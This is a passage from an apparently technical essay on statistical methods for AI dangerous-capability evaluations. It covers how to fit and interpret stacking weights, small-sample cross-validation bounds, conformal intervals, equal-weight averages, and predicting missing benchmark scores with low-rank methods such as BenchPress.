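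Non-negative weights do not guarantee that a better evaluation score will raise the stacked score. In Meta's table, the model that solved the fewest Cybench problems completed the most Hack The Box steps, so the line predicting Hack The Box steps from Cybench results slopes downwards. If Cybench had any weight, solving more of its problems would lower the stacked score. To prevent this, an evaluator has to require the base predictors to slope upwards as well.

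### Weights that sum to one

The super learner, which Mark van der Laan and colleagues introduced in 2007, normally uses non-negative weights that sum to one. *Conformalized Super Learner* (Wu, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the weights with the lowest cross-validated error among all sets that meet both conditions. The standard R software instead fits Breiman's weights by default and then divides each by their sum, as does *The super learner for time-to-event outcomes* (2025).

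Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez write that this rescaling preserves the optimum. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, says that in general it does not, and the four models in the cyber-range example show that Karim is right. Non-negative least squares gives A and B weights of 0.73 and 0.23, which rescale to 0.76 and 0.24 instead of the optimal 0.8 and 0.2. This raises the mean squared error only slightly, from 20 to 20.2. Still, anyone who publishes weights should say which method they used, especially since the usual theoretical guarantee does not directly cover the rescaled version.

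Chen and colleagues find that forcing the weights to sum to one can make predictions worse, because weights that sum to slightly less than one shrink the predictions towards zero, which often reduces error. For a dangerous capability, though, this shrinkage makes the model look less dangerous. With weights of 0.73 and 0.23, if both predictors say that a model will complete 90% of the range, the stacked score is 87%. I expect few safety teams would want a method that does this by design, although the effect is only a few points when the sum is near one.

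Weights that are non-negative and sum to one keep the stacked score between the lowest and highest base predictions. Breiman thought this was why such weights work well. It also means that if all five predictors underestimate how dangerous a model is, the stacked score does too.

Karim mentions a case in which non-negative least squares sets every weight to zero. The software prints a warning but keeps the zeros, so every model gets a stacked score of zero. This can't happen if the target and all the predictions are positive, because a small positive weight would always fit better than zero. But uplift can be negative, as when people with AI do worse than people without it. If uplift is the target, a stacked score of zero could mean that none of the evaluations helped predict it, which is very different from a prediction of no uplift.

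### Weights that vary with the case

Using a single set of weights assumes that each evaluation is equally informative about weak and strong models, which is often false. If every weak model scores zero on a hard cyber range, those scores don't distinguish the weak models from each other. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a stronger model could not score higher.

Wakayama and Sugasawa (2024), in *Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking*, let the weights change with some feature x of the case. The weight on predictor j is

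wⱼ(x) = μⱼ + γⱼ₁E₁(x) + … + γⱼₘEₘ(x),

where E₁ to Eₘ are fixed functions, each of which is, for instance, large near one value of x and small elsewhere. The fit finds the μs and γs by minimising the out-of-fold squared error plus a penalty on large γs. With a very strong penalty, the weights hardly vary and the method reduces to ordinary stacking. In their application to land prices, x is the location. For AI models it could be the release date or the score on a general benchmark.

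A more drastic version chooses a single predictor for each kind of case. *Conditional Super Learner* (Valdes, Interian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with house prices, dividing a map into three regions with a separate predictor for each. The algorithm alternates between using cross-validated errors to redraw the regions and refitting the predictors within them.

Both teams report problems on which their method beat ordinary stacking, but 24 reference models are too few to support much extra flexibility. Five evaluations and four functions require 25 numbers (five μs and 20 γs), one more than the number of models. The penalty makes the calculation possible, but it also determines much of the answer. Dividing the models into three regions would leave an average of eight in each. A new frontier model would also be at the edge of the data, where only the few strongest reference models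 have much influence on its weights. A single set of weights is probably the better choice, and the evaluator can leave out tests that no longer distinguish between strong models.

### What a weight measures

*Combination of Forecasts* shows that one can also obtain the two-predictor weight w₁ by regressing the gap between the target and B's prediction on the gap between A's prediction and B's. So a weight of 0.8 on A means that when A and B disagreed about a reference model, the target tended to lie about four fifths of the way from B's prediction to A's. The weight describes how to settle disagreements between these two predictors about this target, and it has no effect when they agree.

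A weight therefore depends on which other predictors are present. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez recommend always including one that ignores the data and predicts the average outcome, as a benchmark. In Meta's table, with exploit writing as the target, the written test had a weight of 0.33 and Cybench 0.67. Adding the average of the other models as a third predictor gives that average a weight of 0.56 and lowers Cybench to 0.44 and the written test to 0, although neither the test nor the target has changed. The average alone has a mean squared error of 0.44, lower than 0.53 for Cybench and 0.88 for the written test, so neither evaluation is much use by itself for predicting exploit writing in these four models.

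The weights also depend on the target, as the switch from Hack The Box to exploit writing showed, and on the measure of error. In an example by Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez, the weights minimise squared error, but one base predictor ranks sick people above healthy ones slightly better than the stacked combination does.

The weights reflect how much each test helps predict the target, not how severe each danger is. If the target is performance on a cyber range, a virology test may get zero weight because it adds no information about hacking beyond what the cyber tests provide, however bad a pandemic would be. Using the average of a cyber result and a biology result as the target doesn't make the weights track severity, because squared error gives most influence to whichever result varies more between the reference models. The weights can account for severity only if the target is deliberately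 chosen to do so.

The weights also don't measure the quality of a test. A badly designed test can get a high weight if it shares the target's flaws, for example if models lose marks for refusing on both. And a good test can get a weight of zero because another test already provides the same information, as happened to B when its errors were correlated with A's. Without A, B would be the only predictor and have a weight of 1. So a weight of zero isn't a good reason to stop running a test. If questions from the test with the higher weight leak into training data, the evaluator may need the other one.

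Tests that no reference model has passed are a worse problem. Before any model had completed AISI's 32-step attack, every model scored zero for full completion. A base predictor can't learn a slope from a column of zeros, so it can only predict the average of the target. When a new model first completes the attack, the stacked score will not change, although people most need to know about this result. Any report of a stacked score should list such first successes separately.

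The weights are also not probabilities, although they are non-negative and sum to one. A weight of 0.8 on a virology test does not mean an 80% chance that the model can help to make a virus. The evaluator computes the weights before the new model takes any test and uses the same weights for every model she assesses, so all the evidence about whether this particular model has the capability is in its scores.

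### How much the weights move

The denominator of the two-predictor formula is the mean squared difference between the predictions. If two evaluations are nearly duplicates, this denominator is close to zero, so a small change in the data can change the weights greatly.

We can pair predictor A, whose errors are 5, −5, 5 and −5, with a near-duplicate, C, whose predictions differ only for the fourth model. If C predicts 84 for that model, its error is −4. The formula gives A a weight of −4, so under the constraints C gets all the weight. If C predicts 86 instead, its error is −6 and the formula gives A a weight of 6, so A gets all the weight. Changing one prediction by two percentage points therefore moves all the weight from one predictor to the other.

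OpenAI's and SecureBio's runs of the same virology questions are near-duplicates of this kind. If someone entered them as separate columns, the split of weight between them would be mostly accidental. Any split between two identical columns fits equally well, which is a simple case of Wu and colleagues' point that the best weights need not be unique. Merz and Pazzani, in *Combining Neural Network Regression Estimates with Regularized Linear Weights*, treat redundancy among the predictors as a problem that any combining method has to address.

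Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez's examples show the same instability with far more data than an evaluator would have. They fitted a lasso (a regression that shrinks its coefficients) and a random forest to 400 simulated patients, and got weights of 0.685 and 0.315. A later run on the same patients, with different random numbers for the folds and the forest, gave 0.841 and 0.159.

A larger example had 700 simulated patients and 20 predictors, including a lasso and an ordinary logistic regression, which are closely related methods. Across ten fits, each leaving out a different tenth of the patients, the logistic regression's weight ranged from 0 to 0.75 and the lasso's from 0 to 0.79, although the two had the same average error to two decimal places. Someone who saw only one of these fits could have concluded that one of the methods was useless.

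The stacked score can be stable even when the weights are not. When the weights swap between A and C, the stacked score for the fourth model changes only from 84 to 85, because A and C nearly agree. Unstable weights become a problem when two tests that used to give similar results differ on a new model, perhaps because the model has memorised the answers to one of them or refuses to answer its questions. If one base predictor then gives 85 and the other 50, the stacked score could be either, depending on which predictor happened to get the weight in the fit.

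An evaluator can guard against this by merging near-duplicate tests into one column before fitting the weights. She can also refit with different folds and with individual reference models left out, and publish the range of each weight. Karim similarly recommends comparing estimates of treatment effects by their medians over many random splits, not by single runs. Publishing the base predictions next to the stacked score also helps, since a sudden gap between two tests that used to agree may be more informative than their weighted average.

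## What cross-validation guarantees with a few dozen models

It matters that the weights swing from one fit to the next, because theory doesn't guarantee a good stacked score with only a few dozen reference models. Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* that, in theory, a super learner performs as well as possible in large samples, given the predictors it combines. But the proofs establish very little about samples this small, and they assume that the reference models are independent draws from one population, which AI models are not.

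### The oracle inequality

An evaluator with three base predictors might consider every way of dividing a total weight of 1 among them in steps of 0.1, and pick whichever of the 66 combinations has the lowest cross-validated error. The oracle combination is the one with the lowest true error, which is the error averaged over all the models the population could produce. She can't identify the oracle from a sample, but she can ask how much worse her own choice is likely to be.

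In the original *Super Learner* paper (2007), van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard answer this with an oracle inequality. For any positive number δ,

E[chosen] ≤ (1 + 2δ) × E[oracle] + 2C(δ) × (1 + log M) / (np).

E[chosen] and E[oracle] are the expected excess errors of the two combinations. Excess error is the mean squared error minus the part no rule could avoid, which exists because two models with identical evaluation scores can still differ on the target. "Expected" means averaged over the samples of reference models the evaluator might have drawn. M is the number of candidate combinations, n is the number of reference models, and p is the share of reference models that each round of cross-validation leaves out.

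The last term is the extra error allowed for choosing from a sample. It is inversely proportional to n and grows only with the logarithm of M, so each extra candidate adds little. For the original 66 combinations, log M is 4.2. With weights in steps of 0.1, five base predictors give 1,001 combinations and a log M of 6.9, and ten give 92,378 combinations and a log M of 11.4.

A smaller δ brings the multiplier closer to 1 but makes C(δ) larger. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, show that δ can even be zero, but then the last term shrinks only as 1/√n.

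The oracle combination can still be inaccurate. If all three evaluations test book knowledge and the target depends on something else, the oracle is the best of 66 bad combinations, and the inequality still holds. Even if the excess error were zero, the unavoidable error would remain, and it is large when the scores contain little information about the target. The comparison also holds only on average, and only for new models from the same population as the reference models.

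The size of the last term depends on a constant. *The state learner* (Munch and Gerds, 2024) gives explicit constants for a version of stacking that predicts when an event such as a death will happen. If the follow-up period counts as one unit of time, the excess error on that paper's scale can't exceed 2. With 30 cases, five folds, 66 candidates and δ = 1, the last term is about 560, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 168,000 cases. The paper's problem differs from ours and its constants are probably much larger than necessary, but no plausible improvement would make this kind of bound useful for 30 cases.

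The theorem covers a choice from a finite list, which may grow with the sample size n, but no faster than some power of n. Wu and Benkeser (2022), in *A Huber loss-based super learner with applications to healthcare expenditures*, make the same assumption and call it standard. As Karim notes, this finite-grid result does not directly cover the rescaled non-negative least-squares weights that the usual software produces. It is relevant, however, to the weights that actually minimise cross-validated error among those summing to one, because an ever finer grid approaches that minimum.

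An evaluator can avoid the problem by searching the grid herself, since a computer can quickly check 66 or even 92,378 combinations. Steps of 0.1 are coarse, but a few dozen models cannot determine the weights more precisely than that. The theorem she relies on would still be about predictors fitted to the training folds, whereas the final stacked score uses predictors refitted to all the models.

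### A bound for 30 models

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives simpler numbers. If n independent losses all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is more than ε away from the true mean is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With M candidates, the chance that at least one average is that far off is at most M times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives

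ε = √(ln(2M / 0.05) / (2n)).

For 66 candidates and 30 reference models, this is √(7.88 / 60), or about 0.36.

That is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the target might be the share of a cyber range that a model completes, with squared error as the loss. If the best candidate has an average loss of 0.05 on the 30 models, its predictions typically miss by about 22 percentage points. Under the bound, its true loss could be as high as 0.41, which means a typical miss of 64 points.

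The calculation also assumes that the evaluator fixed the base predictors beforehand, for instance by fitting the lines to an older group of models. If she fitted the lines to the same 30 models, their losses would depend on each other and Hoeffding's inequality would not apply. So she needs 30 models in addition to those used to fit the lines.

Most of the uncertainty comes from having few models, not from trying many weights. Even for a single combination chosen in advance, ε is still 0.25. Reducing ε to 0.05 with 66 candidates would take 1,576 reference models.

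Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every loss is either 0 or 1, so the bound can be this loose even when stacking works. If the 30 losses averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.07, the ordinary standard error would be only 0.013, and the stacked score might well predict accurately, though the bound is too loose to establish that.

However, the ordinary standard error is only trustworthy if there are no rare, very large misses, and 30 models are too few to rule those out. If the stacked score is completely wrong, with a loss of 1, for one model in 20, there is a 21% chance that a sample of 30 contains no such model. For dangerous capabilities, those are the models an evaluator would most want to know about.

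### Why 30 models are fewer than 30 cases

The reference models are related, although we have treated them as independent so far. A developer's models share data, methods and often safety training. Different developers also train on much of the same public text, and some train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). If a test's questions leaked into one model's training data and inflated its score, the same has probably happened to related models, so the scores of thirty models can contain the same few errors many times.

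Phillips and colleagues advise counting independent clusters, not individual cases, as the sample size. If 30 models come from six developers and each developer's models are near-copies of each other, n is 6 and Hoeffding's ε rises from 0.36 to 0.81. That is too pessimistic because a developer's successive models do differ, but six may also be too many if one developer distilled another's models. The effective sample size is an unknown number between 1 and 30.

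A yes-or-no target reduces the effective sample size further. By Phillips and colleagues' rule of thumb, it is at most five times the number of cases with the rarer outcome. If only three of 30 models have completed an attack, the effective sample size is at most 15, even before any allowance for shared developers.

### What to leave out

The choice of folds determines what the cross-validated error measures. Leaving out one model at a time shows how well the stacked score predicts a model whose close relatives are in the table, which is useful for a minor update. Leaving out all of a developer's models shows how well it predicts a model from a new developer. To imitate the situation before a release, the evaluator has to predict each model only from those that came before it.

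Meta's four models illustrate the difference. Meta made two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model, so leaving out one developer can remove half the table. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder came out before the other two, so one can also fit the lines to that pair and predict the later pair. With the share of Hack The Box steps as the target, the mean squared errors are:

| What each round leaves out | Written test | Cybench |
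|---|---|---|
| One model | 12.5 | 64.8 |
| One developer | 13.2 | 373.6 |
| The two later models | 102.3 | 148.3 |

The written test does about equally well in the first two rows. Cybench does far worse when both of Meta's models are missing, because the line then predicts that Llama 4 Maverick will complete 89% of the steps, but it completed 54%.

In the last row, both evaluations overestimate the two later models, the written test by 9 and 11 percentage points and Cybench by 12 and 13. Any weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one, including the oracle combination, must therefore overestimate them by at least 9 and 11 points. Cross-validation that left out one model at a time did not reveal this problem. A line through two models with almost the same score is an extreme case, but the same problem could also go unnoticed in a longer table.

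If an evaluator with 24 reference models validates by leaving out later models, and wants at least 12 models for the first fit, she gets out-of-fold predictions for only the other 12. She could reasonably fit the weights by leaving out one developer at a time instead, and report the error on later models separately. If the error on later models is much larger than the leave-one-developer-out error, she should quote it in a release decision.

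For very small samples, Phillips and colleagues recommend leaving out one case at a time, so that each training set is almost the whole sample. But the training sets then overlap almost completely, which tends to make the error estimate more variable. The theory is also weakest for this method. Van der Vaart and colleagues say that their methods cannot analyse leave-one-out cross-validation, and the results in Dudoit and van der Laan's *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment* (2003) require the held-out groups to grow without limit. An evaluator who follows the sensible advice to leave out one of 24 models at a time therefore can't cite these oracle inequalities, although other statisticians have studied the leave-one-out method for particular kinds of regression.

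### Intervals around a stacked score

A safety team may care more about how far off the stacked score could be for the model it is evaluating than about whether the weights are nearly optimal. Conformal prediction uses the stacked score's errors on other models to construct an interval for the new model's target. In the simplest version, the evaluator fits everything on one group of models and then measures the errors on a second group, the calibration models.

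The method assumes that the calibration models and the new model are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. With 19 calibration models, each of the 20 models is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new model has a 1 in 20 chance of a larger error than any calibration model. The interval from the stacked score minus the largest calibration error to the stacked score plus that error therefore contains the true target at least 95% of the time.

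With 18 calibration models the chance is 1 in 19, or 5.3%, slightly above the 5% that a 95% interval allows, and there is no larger error to use instead. Under the convention in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates's *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the interval then includes every possible value, which for a target between 0% and 100% is the whole range. A 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration models to exclude any value.

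With n calibration models and a permitted failure rate of α, the evaluator sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the interval's half-width. For a 95% interval, this is the largest error for any n from 19 to 38, so a single odd model can set the width. If the stacked score is within 10 points for 18 models and off by 30 for the 19th, a new model with a stacked score of 60% gets an interval from 30% to 90%. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) studies this kind of instability and measures it by how much the average size of the interval varies from one calibration sample to another.

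If only underestimates matter, the evaluator can sort the signed errors and compute just an upper limit, so overestimates no longer widen the interval. She still needs at least 19 models for 95% coverage.

Setting aside 19 of 24 models would leave only five for fitting the lines and weights. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by repeating the fit many times. The evaluator supposes that the new model's target is, say, 60%, adds the model to the table as a 25th row and refits everything. She keeps 60% in the interval if the new row's error is not unusually large compared with the other rows' errors. She repeats this for 61%, 62% and so on. This is practical with straight lines and a small table, as long as the fitting procedure treats every row alike. The minimums of 19 and 99 still apply.

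The 95% is an average over all possible calibration samples. For any one sample, the true coverage (the share of new models whose target falls inside the interval) could be higher or lower. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the distribution of the true coverage depends only on the nominal level and the number of calibration cases. With 19 calibration models and a 95% interval, the probability that the true coverage is below x is x¹⁹, so there is a 13.5% chance that it is below 90%.

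To be 95% sure of at least 95% coverage, an evaluator would need 59 calibration models and would have to use the largest error among them. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes a search for such minimums. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. With that many, a 90% interval has about a 96% chance of true coverage between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

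Coverage is also an average over new models, so the interval can miss often on unusual models, which may well be the most capable ones. If nine in ten new models are ordinary and the interval always contains their targets, it can miss the targets of half the unusual models and still have 95% coverage.

Exchangeability is the assumption least likely to hold for AI models. It is less strict than independence, but it still requires that the new model was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence. A new frontier model fails this condition almost by definition, because it is the latest and often the strongest. The interval still describes how large past errors were, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

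### When equal weights do better

A plain average of the base predictions may be just as good as a fitted combination, given how little can be proved about fitted weights from the data. Economists have combined forecasts for more than fifty years and have repeatedly found that simple averages beat elaborate methods of fitting the weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts an explanation by Smith and Wallis that if the best weights are close to equal, estimating them can add more error than they remove relative to equal weights.

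With two base predictors, we can work out roughly when fitting pays. Let D be the mean squared difference between their predictions, w* the best weight on the first predictor, and R the mean squared error of the best combination. Using a weight w instead of w* raises the mean squared error by D(w − w*)², so equal weights cost D(0.5 − w*)². A fitted weight scatters around w*, which costs about R/n on average. Fitting therefore pays when

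n > R / (D(0.5 − w*)²).

In the cyber-range example, the errors of predictors A and B were uncorrelated and typically 5 and 10 points. If this held for all models, D would be 125, w* would be 0.8 and R would be 20. Fitting the weight would be worthwhile with as few as two reference models, because A is so much better than B.

If the typical errors are instead 5 and 6 points, with a correlation of one third, the best weights are about 0.63 and 0.37, but they reduce the mean squared error only from 20.25 with equal weights to 19.5. It takes at least 27 reference models for fitted weights to do better than equal weights on average. With 24, equal weights are better on average, but the difference is too small to matter.

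With five base predictors, only four weights need to be estimated, since the fifth follows from the others. Estimating them adds about 4R/n to the prediction error. For 24 independent models this is a sixth of R, so fitting the weights helps only if equal weights are at least that much worse than the best weights. Requiring non-negative weights reduces the added error, while related models increase it.

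*Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that equal weights are optimal if all forecast errors have the same variance and every pair has the same covariance. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) says that assuming equal performance is arguably a plausible default when nobody knows which forecast is best. This assumption seems reasonable for several written tests of laboratory skill, but less so for a mix of a demanding cyber range and a quiz on which every new model gets nearly full marks.

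*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the puzzle to how combinations are estimated and compared. It argues that the usual tests have little power to detect a real advantage, which favours the simple average, and that estimating the weights more efficiently can avoid the problem where feasible. Its empirical example uses daily financial returns, which are much more plentiful than AI models. A cross-validated win for equal weights on 24 models is therefore weak evidence that the evaluations are equally informative, and a narrow win for fitted weights is weak evidence that some are more informative than others.

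Fitting the weights helps when there is a lot of data. Wakayama and Sugasawa trained three models of land prices on 186,149 listings and tested them on 8,768 later ones. The average error was 18.3% with equal weights, 17.2% with ordinary stacking, and 16.5% when the weights could vary by place and time. The best single model had an error of 19.6%, so equal weights still did better than any one model, even though the worst of the three had an error of 34.9%. The models differed greatly, and there were thousands of times more data than an evaluator would have, yet equal weights achieved just over half of ordinary stacking's improvement over the best single model.

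*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Hendry and Clements showing that fitted weights may do worse than a simple average when all the forecasting models are somewhat wrong and the inputs shift abruptly. New safety training that makes models refuse more test questions would be one such shift.

An evaluator can use cross-validation to choose between stacked and equal weights. Phillips and colleagues recommend entering the stacked combination as one more candidate beside the individual predictors and keeping whichever has the lowest cross-validated error. The evaluator could enter the equal-weight average as well. She has to refit the stacking weights without each held-out group, or the stacked combination will have an unfair advantage because its weights were fitted to the same results used to score it. If the errors are close, I would use equal weights, because they are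 easier to explain and can't overfit.

Equal weights still favor whichever subject has the most tests. An average of three virology tests and one cyber test gives virology three quarters of the weight, so choosing the tests in effect sets the weights. The evaluator should fix the list of tests before looking at the target values, or she can overfit through her choice of tests even with equal weights.

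## How well some evaluations predict others

The best evidence on how accurately scores on some tests predict a missing score on another comes from ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, because far more models have been tested on them. This evidence is encouraging for typical cases but much less so for unusual models and new tests, and dangerous-capability evaluations often involve both.

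### Two numbers per model

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects published scores for 84 models from 13 developers on 133 benchmarks. Its 2,604 scores cover 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. More than half of the benchmarks test mathematics, coding or tool use. One benchmark, CyberGym, tests hacking by describing a known flaw in a program and asking the model to make the program crash.

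The table turned out to be approximately "rank 2", meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to reconstruct most of the scores. The method that does this, BenchPress, first replaces a score of s per cent with log(s / (100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 on the new scale, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. BenchPress then puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each missing entry as

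overall mean + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The offsets are the average distances of the model and the benchmark from the overall mean. The two u's belong to the model and the two v's to the benchmark. To find them, BenchPress holds the v's fixed and solves for the u's by least squares, then holds the u's fixed and solves for the v's, and repeats. A penalty discourages large values. Finally, BenchPress converts the predictions back into percentages.

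The first factor tracks general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates benchmarks of coding and long documents from those of competition mathematics and web search. CyberGym is one of the five benchmarks furthest towards the mathematics and search end, so a model's hacking score seems to depend on the second factor as well as on general capability.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two reasons for using two factors. When they hid some scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors, two gave the lowest error. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variance in blocks of the table with no gaps. The second reason is weaker because the blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and once the averages are subtracted, six models can vary in at most five directions. It isn't very surprising that two of the five directions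 account for 95.9% of the variance.

In repeated tests where a random half of each model's known scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. On two collections compiled by other groups, it was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 and 7.0 for guessing each benchmark's median.

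OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted scores even more accurately when Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave it the names of the models and benchmarks, along with scores from five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names and 4.7 without them. The names may have let it use real knowledge about the models or simply recall some of the scores.

### Separate lines instead of joint weights

The comparison also included a close relative of stacking. To predict a score on one benchmark, this method picks up to seven others that correlate with it and fits a separate straight line from each. It then averages the lines' predictions p₁, p₂ and so on, weighting each by its R², the share of the variation in the target that the line explains:

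prediction = (R₁²p₁ + R₂²p₂ + …) / (R₁² + R₂² + …).

The best version had a median error of 4.64 points, practically the same as BenchPress's, but it could predict only 84% of the hidden scores. For the rest, too few models had scores on both the target and a suitable predictor.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted the lines separately because many pairs of benchmarks had only 5 to 12 models in common, and they expected coefficients fitted jointly to so few models to overfit. Stacking fits its weights jointly, so in its plain form it needs models that have taken every test involved. In the largest sets of complete scores they report, 42 models had taken the same four benchmarks, but only 11 had taken the same seven. Someone stacking six of those seven tests to predict the other would have 11 reference models.

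R² weights are easy to estimate but can be poor. They ignore overlap, so two near-duplicate tests both get full weight. They also tend to be too close to equal. In the earlier cyber-range example, predictor A had a mean squared error of 25 and B had 100, and the four targets had a variance of 500. If these were the errors of fitted lines, A's R² would be 0.95 and B's 0.80, giving weights of 0.54 and 0.46. The combination would have a mean squared error of 28.3, worse than A alone. The stacking weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gave a mean squared error of 20.

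With so few models, near-equal weights may still be the safer choice. But the comparison of twelve methods did not include stacking, so the good results for R² weights don't show whether jointly fitted weights would have done better or worse.

Small overlaps in the models tested also make it hard to tell which tests are good predictors. For the median benchmark, the highest correlation with any other benchmark was 0.97. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because it is the highest of many correlations and some pairs of benchmarks shared only five models. If two tests are unrelated and their scores are normally distributed, five models will give a correlation beyond ±0.85 about 7% of the time. Out of a hundred unrelated tests, about seven would therefore look like excellent predictors by chance.

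Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a correlation of 0.99 across five models between GDPval, a test of professional work, and a web-search test. They warn that this doesn't mean one skill predicts the other. All five were frontier models, and whichever was strongest overall tended to do best on both.

### What the median errors hide

The median error is 4.6 points, so half of the predictions miss by more than that, some by a lot. The conformal intervals that Zeng and Papailiopoulos designed to contain the true score 90% of the time were about 27 points wide.

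If an evaluator had predicted GPT-6 Astra's scores on all four laboratory tests exactly, with an interval of 13.5 points on either side, the virology interval would lie entirely above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31%, and the tacit-knowledge interval entirely below its threshold of 80%. The other two intervals would contain their thresholds, so the evaluator would still have to run those tests. BenchPress might also be less accurate on such tests than on ordinary benchmarks.

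The strongest models matter most for danger, but predictions are less reliable at the top of a ranking. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in hidden scores with predictions. These correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs of models at least five points apart, but the predicted top tenth on a typical benchmark included only 72.4% of the models that belonged there.

They also tested how well BenchPress predicts a new model's scores from those of older models, which is the case that matters most before a release. The test covered 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 that November. For each one, BenchPress used only the scores of models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own scores chosen at random. The typical error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

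These figures are too flattering, because each known score counted as a prediction with zero error. The effect is largest for models with few published scores:

| Target model | Published scores | Median error, five known | Median error, ten known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

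Ten of Grok 3 Beta's 21 scores are known, so at most eleven are real predictions. The median of ten zeros and eleven real errors is the smallest real error, so the 0.5-point figure reflects only the best prediction in each run. The zeros matter much less for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and going from five known scores to ten helped only a little. Much of the apparent improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 points therefore comes from counting known scores as errors of zero.

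The result for five known scores is more trustworthy. The typical model in this test had 34 scores, and the five known ones count as zero error, so the reported median is about the 43rd percentile of the errors on the hidden scores. The original figure of 4.6 points does not have this problem because it covers only hidden scores.

The zeros also make five benchmarks look better than they are at predicting the rest of a model's scores, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos found they could recover to within 3.93 points. The five are mostly tests of reasoning and academic knowledge, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them by testing candidates on the same table they used to measure the error, and they caution against treating the result as a forecast for other data.

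Finally, these experiments hid only published scores. Many of those scores come from developers, who choose what to report (the paper gives the developers' share as about half in one place and about four fifths in another). A test that nobody has run on a model may differ from the tests that its developer chose to report. To check for this, evaluators would have to run a random sample of the missing tests and compare the results with the predictions.

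### Which models and tests are hard to predict

Some models were about 40 times as hard to predict as others. The main warning sign is the lack of a close match. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress cannot reliably predict a model if no other model in the table has a closely matching profile of abilities. Errors rose when they removed every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target model's.

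Higher-scoring models were easier to predict than weaker ones, and reasoning models were easier to predict than others. But prediction becomes difficult when a new model is well ahead of every model in the table, as a frontier model may be. Zeng and Papailiopoulos think another family of methods, called observational scaling laws, is more suitable for that case.

A test is hard to predict when few models have taken it, when no other test correlates closely with it, or when models' scores on it differ widely. One experiment used 23 benchmarks and varied how many scores on the target benchmark BenchPress was given. With five scores, the 80% intervals were 32.3 points wide and the median error was 5.8 points. With 20 scores, the intervals narrowed to 23.0 points and the median error fell to 4.7. Most of the narrowing came from the first ten scores.

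This is awkward for new, realistic evaluations such as Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory test. Running such a test on ten older models could be more useful than adding another quick test to the table.

Predictions are also better when the reference models are more recent. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third from each of the other two, the middle third gave better predictions than the oldest. An evaluator who never updates her table of reference models should therefore expect the predictions to get worse.

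By contrast, removing every other benchmark on the same topic as the one being predicted did not detectably change the errors. BenchPress appears to rely more on general capability than on knowledge of a particular subject. If hacking ability closely follows general capability, one could predict a model's score on a hacking test from its scores on mathematics tests, but this would not work for a model specially trained in hacking.

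BenchPress's errors are partly predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate the likely error of each prediction from how much different prediction methods disagreed and how much data supported the prediction. For the fifth of tests with the lowest estimated error, the median error was 1.83 points. An evaluator with limited time could leave those tests until last and start with the ones whose results are hardest to predict.

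### A capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use one number per model. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains an updated version of their method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original model is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where the score runs from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 39% and 79%.

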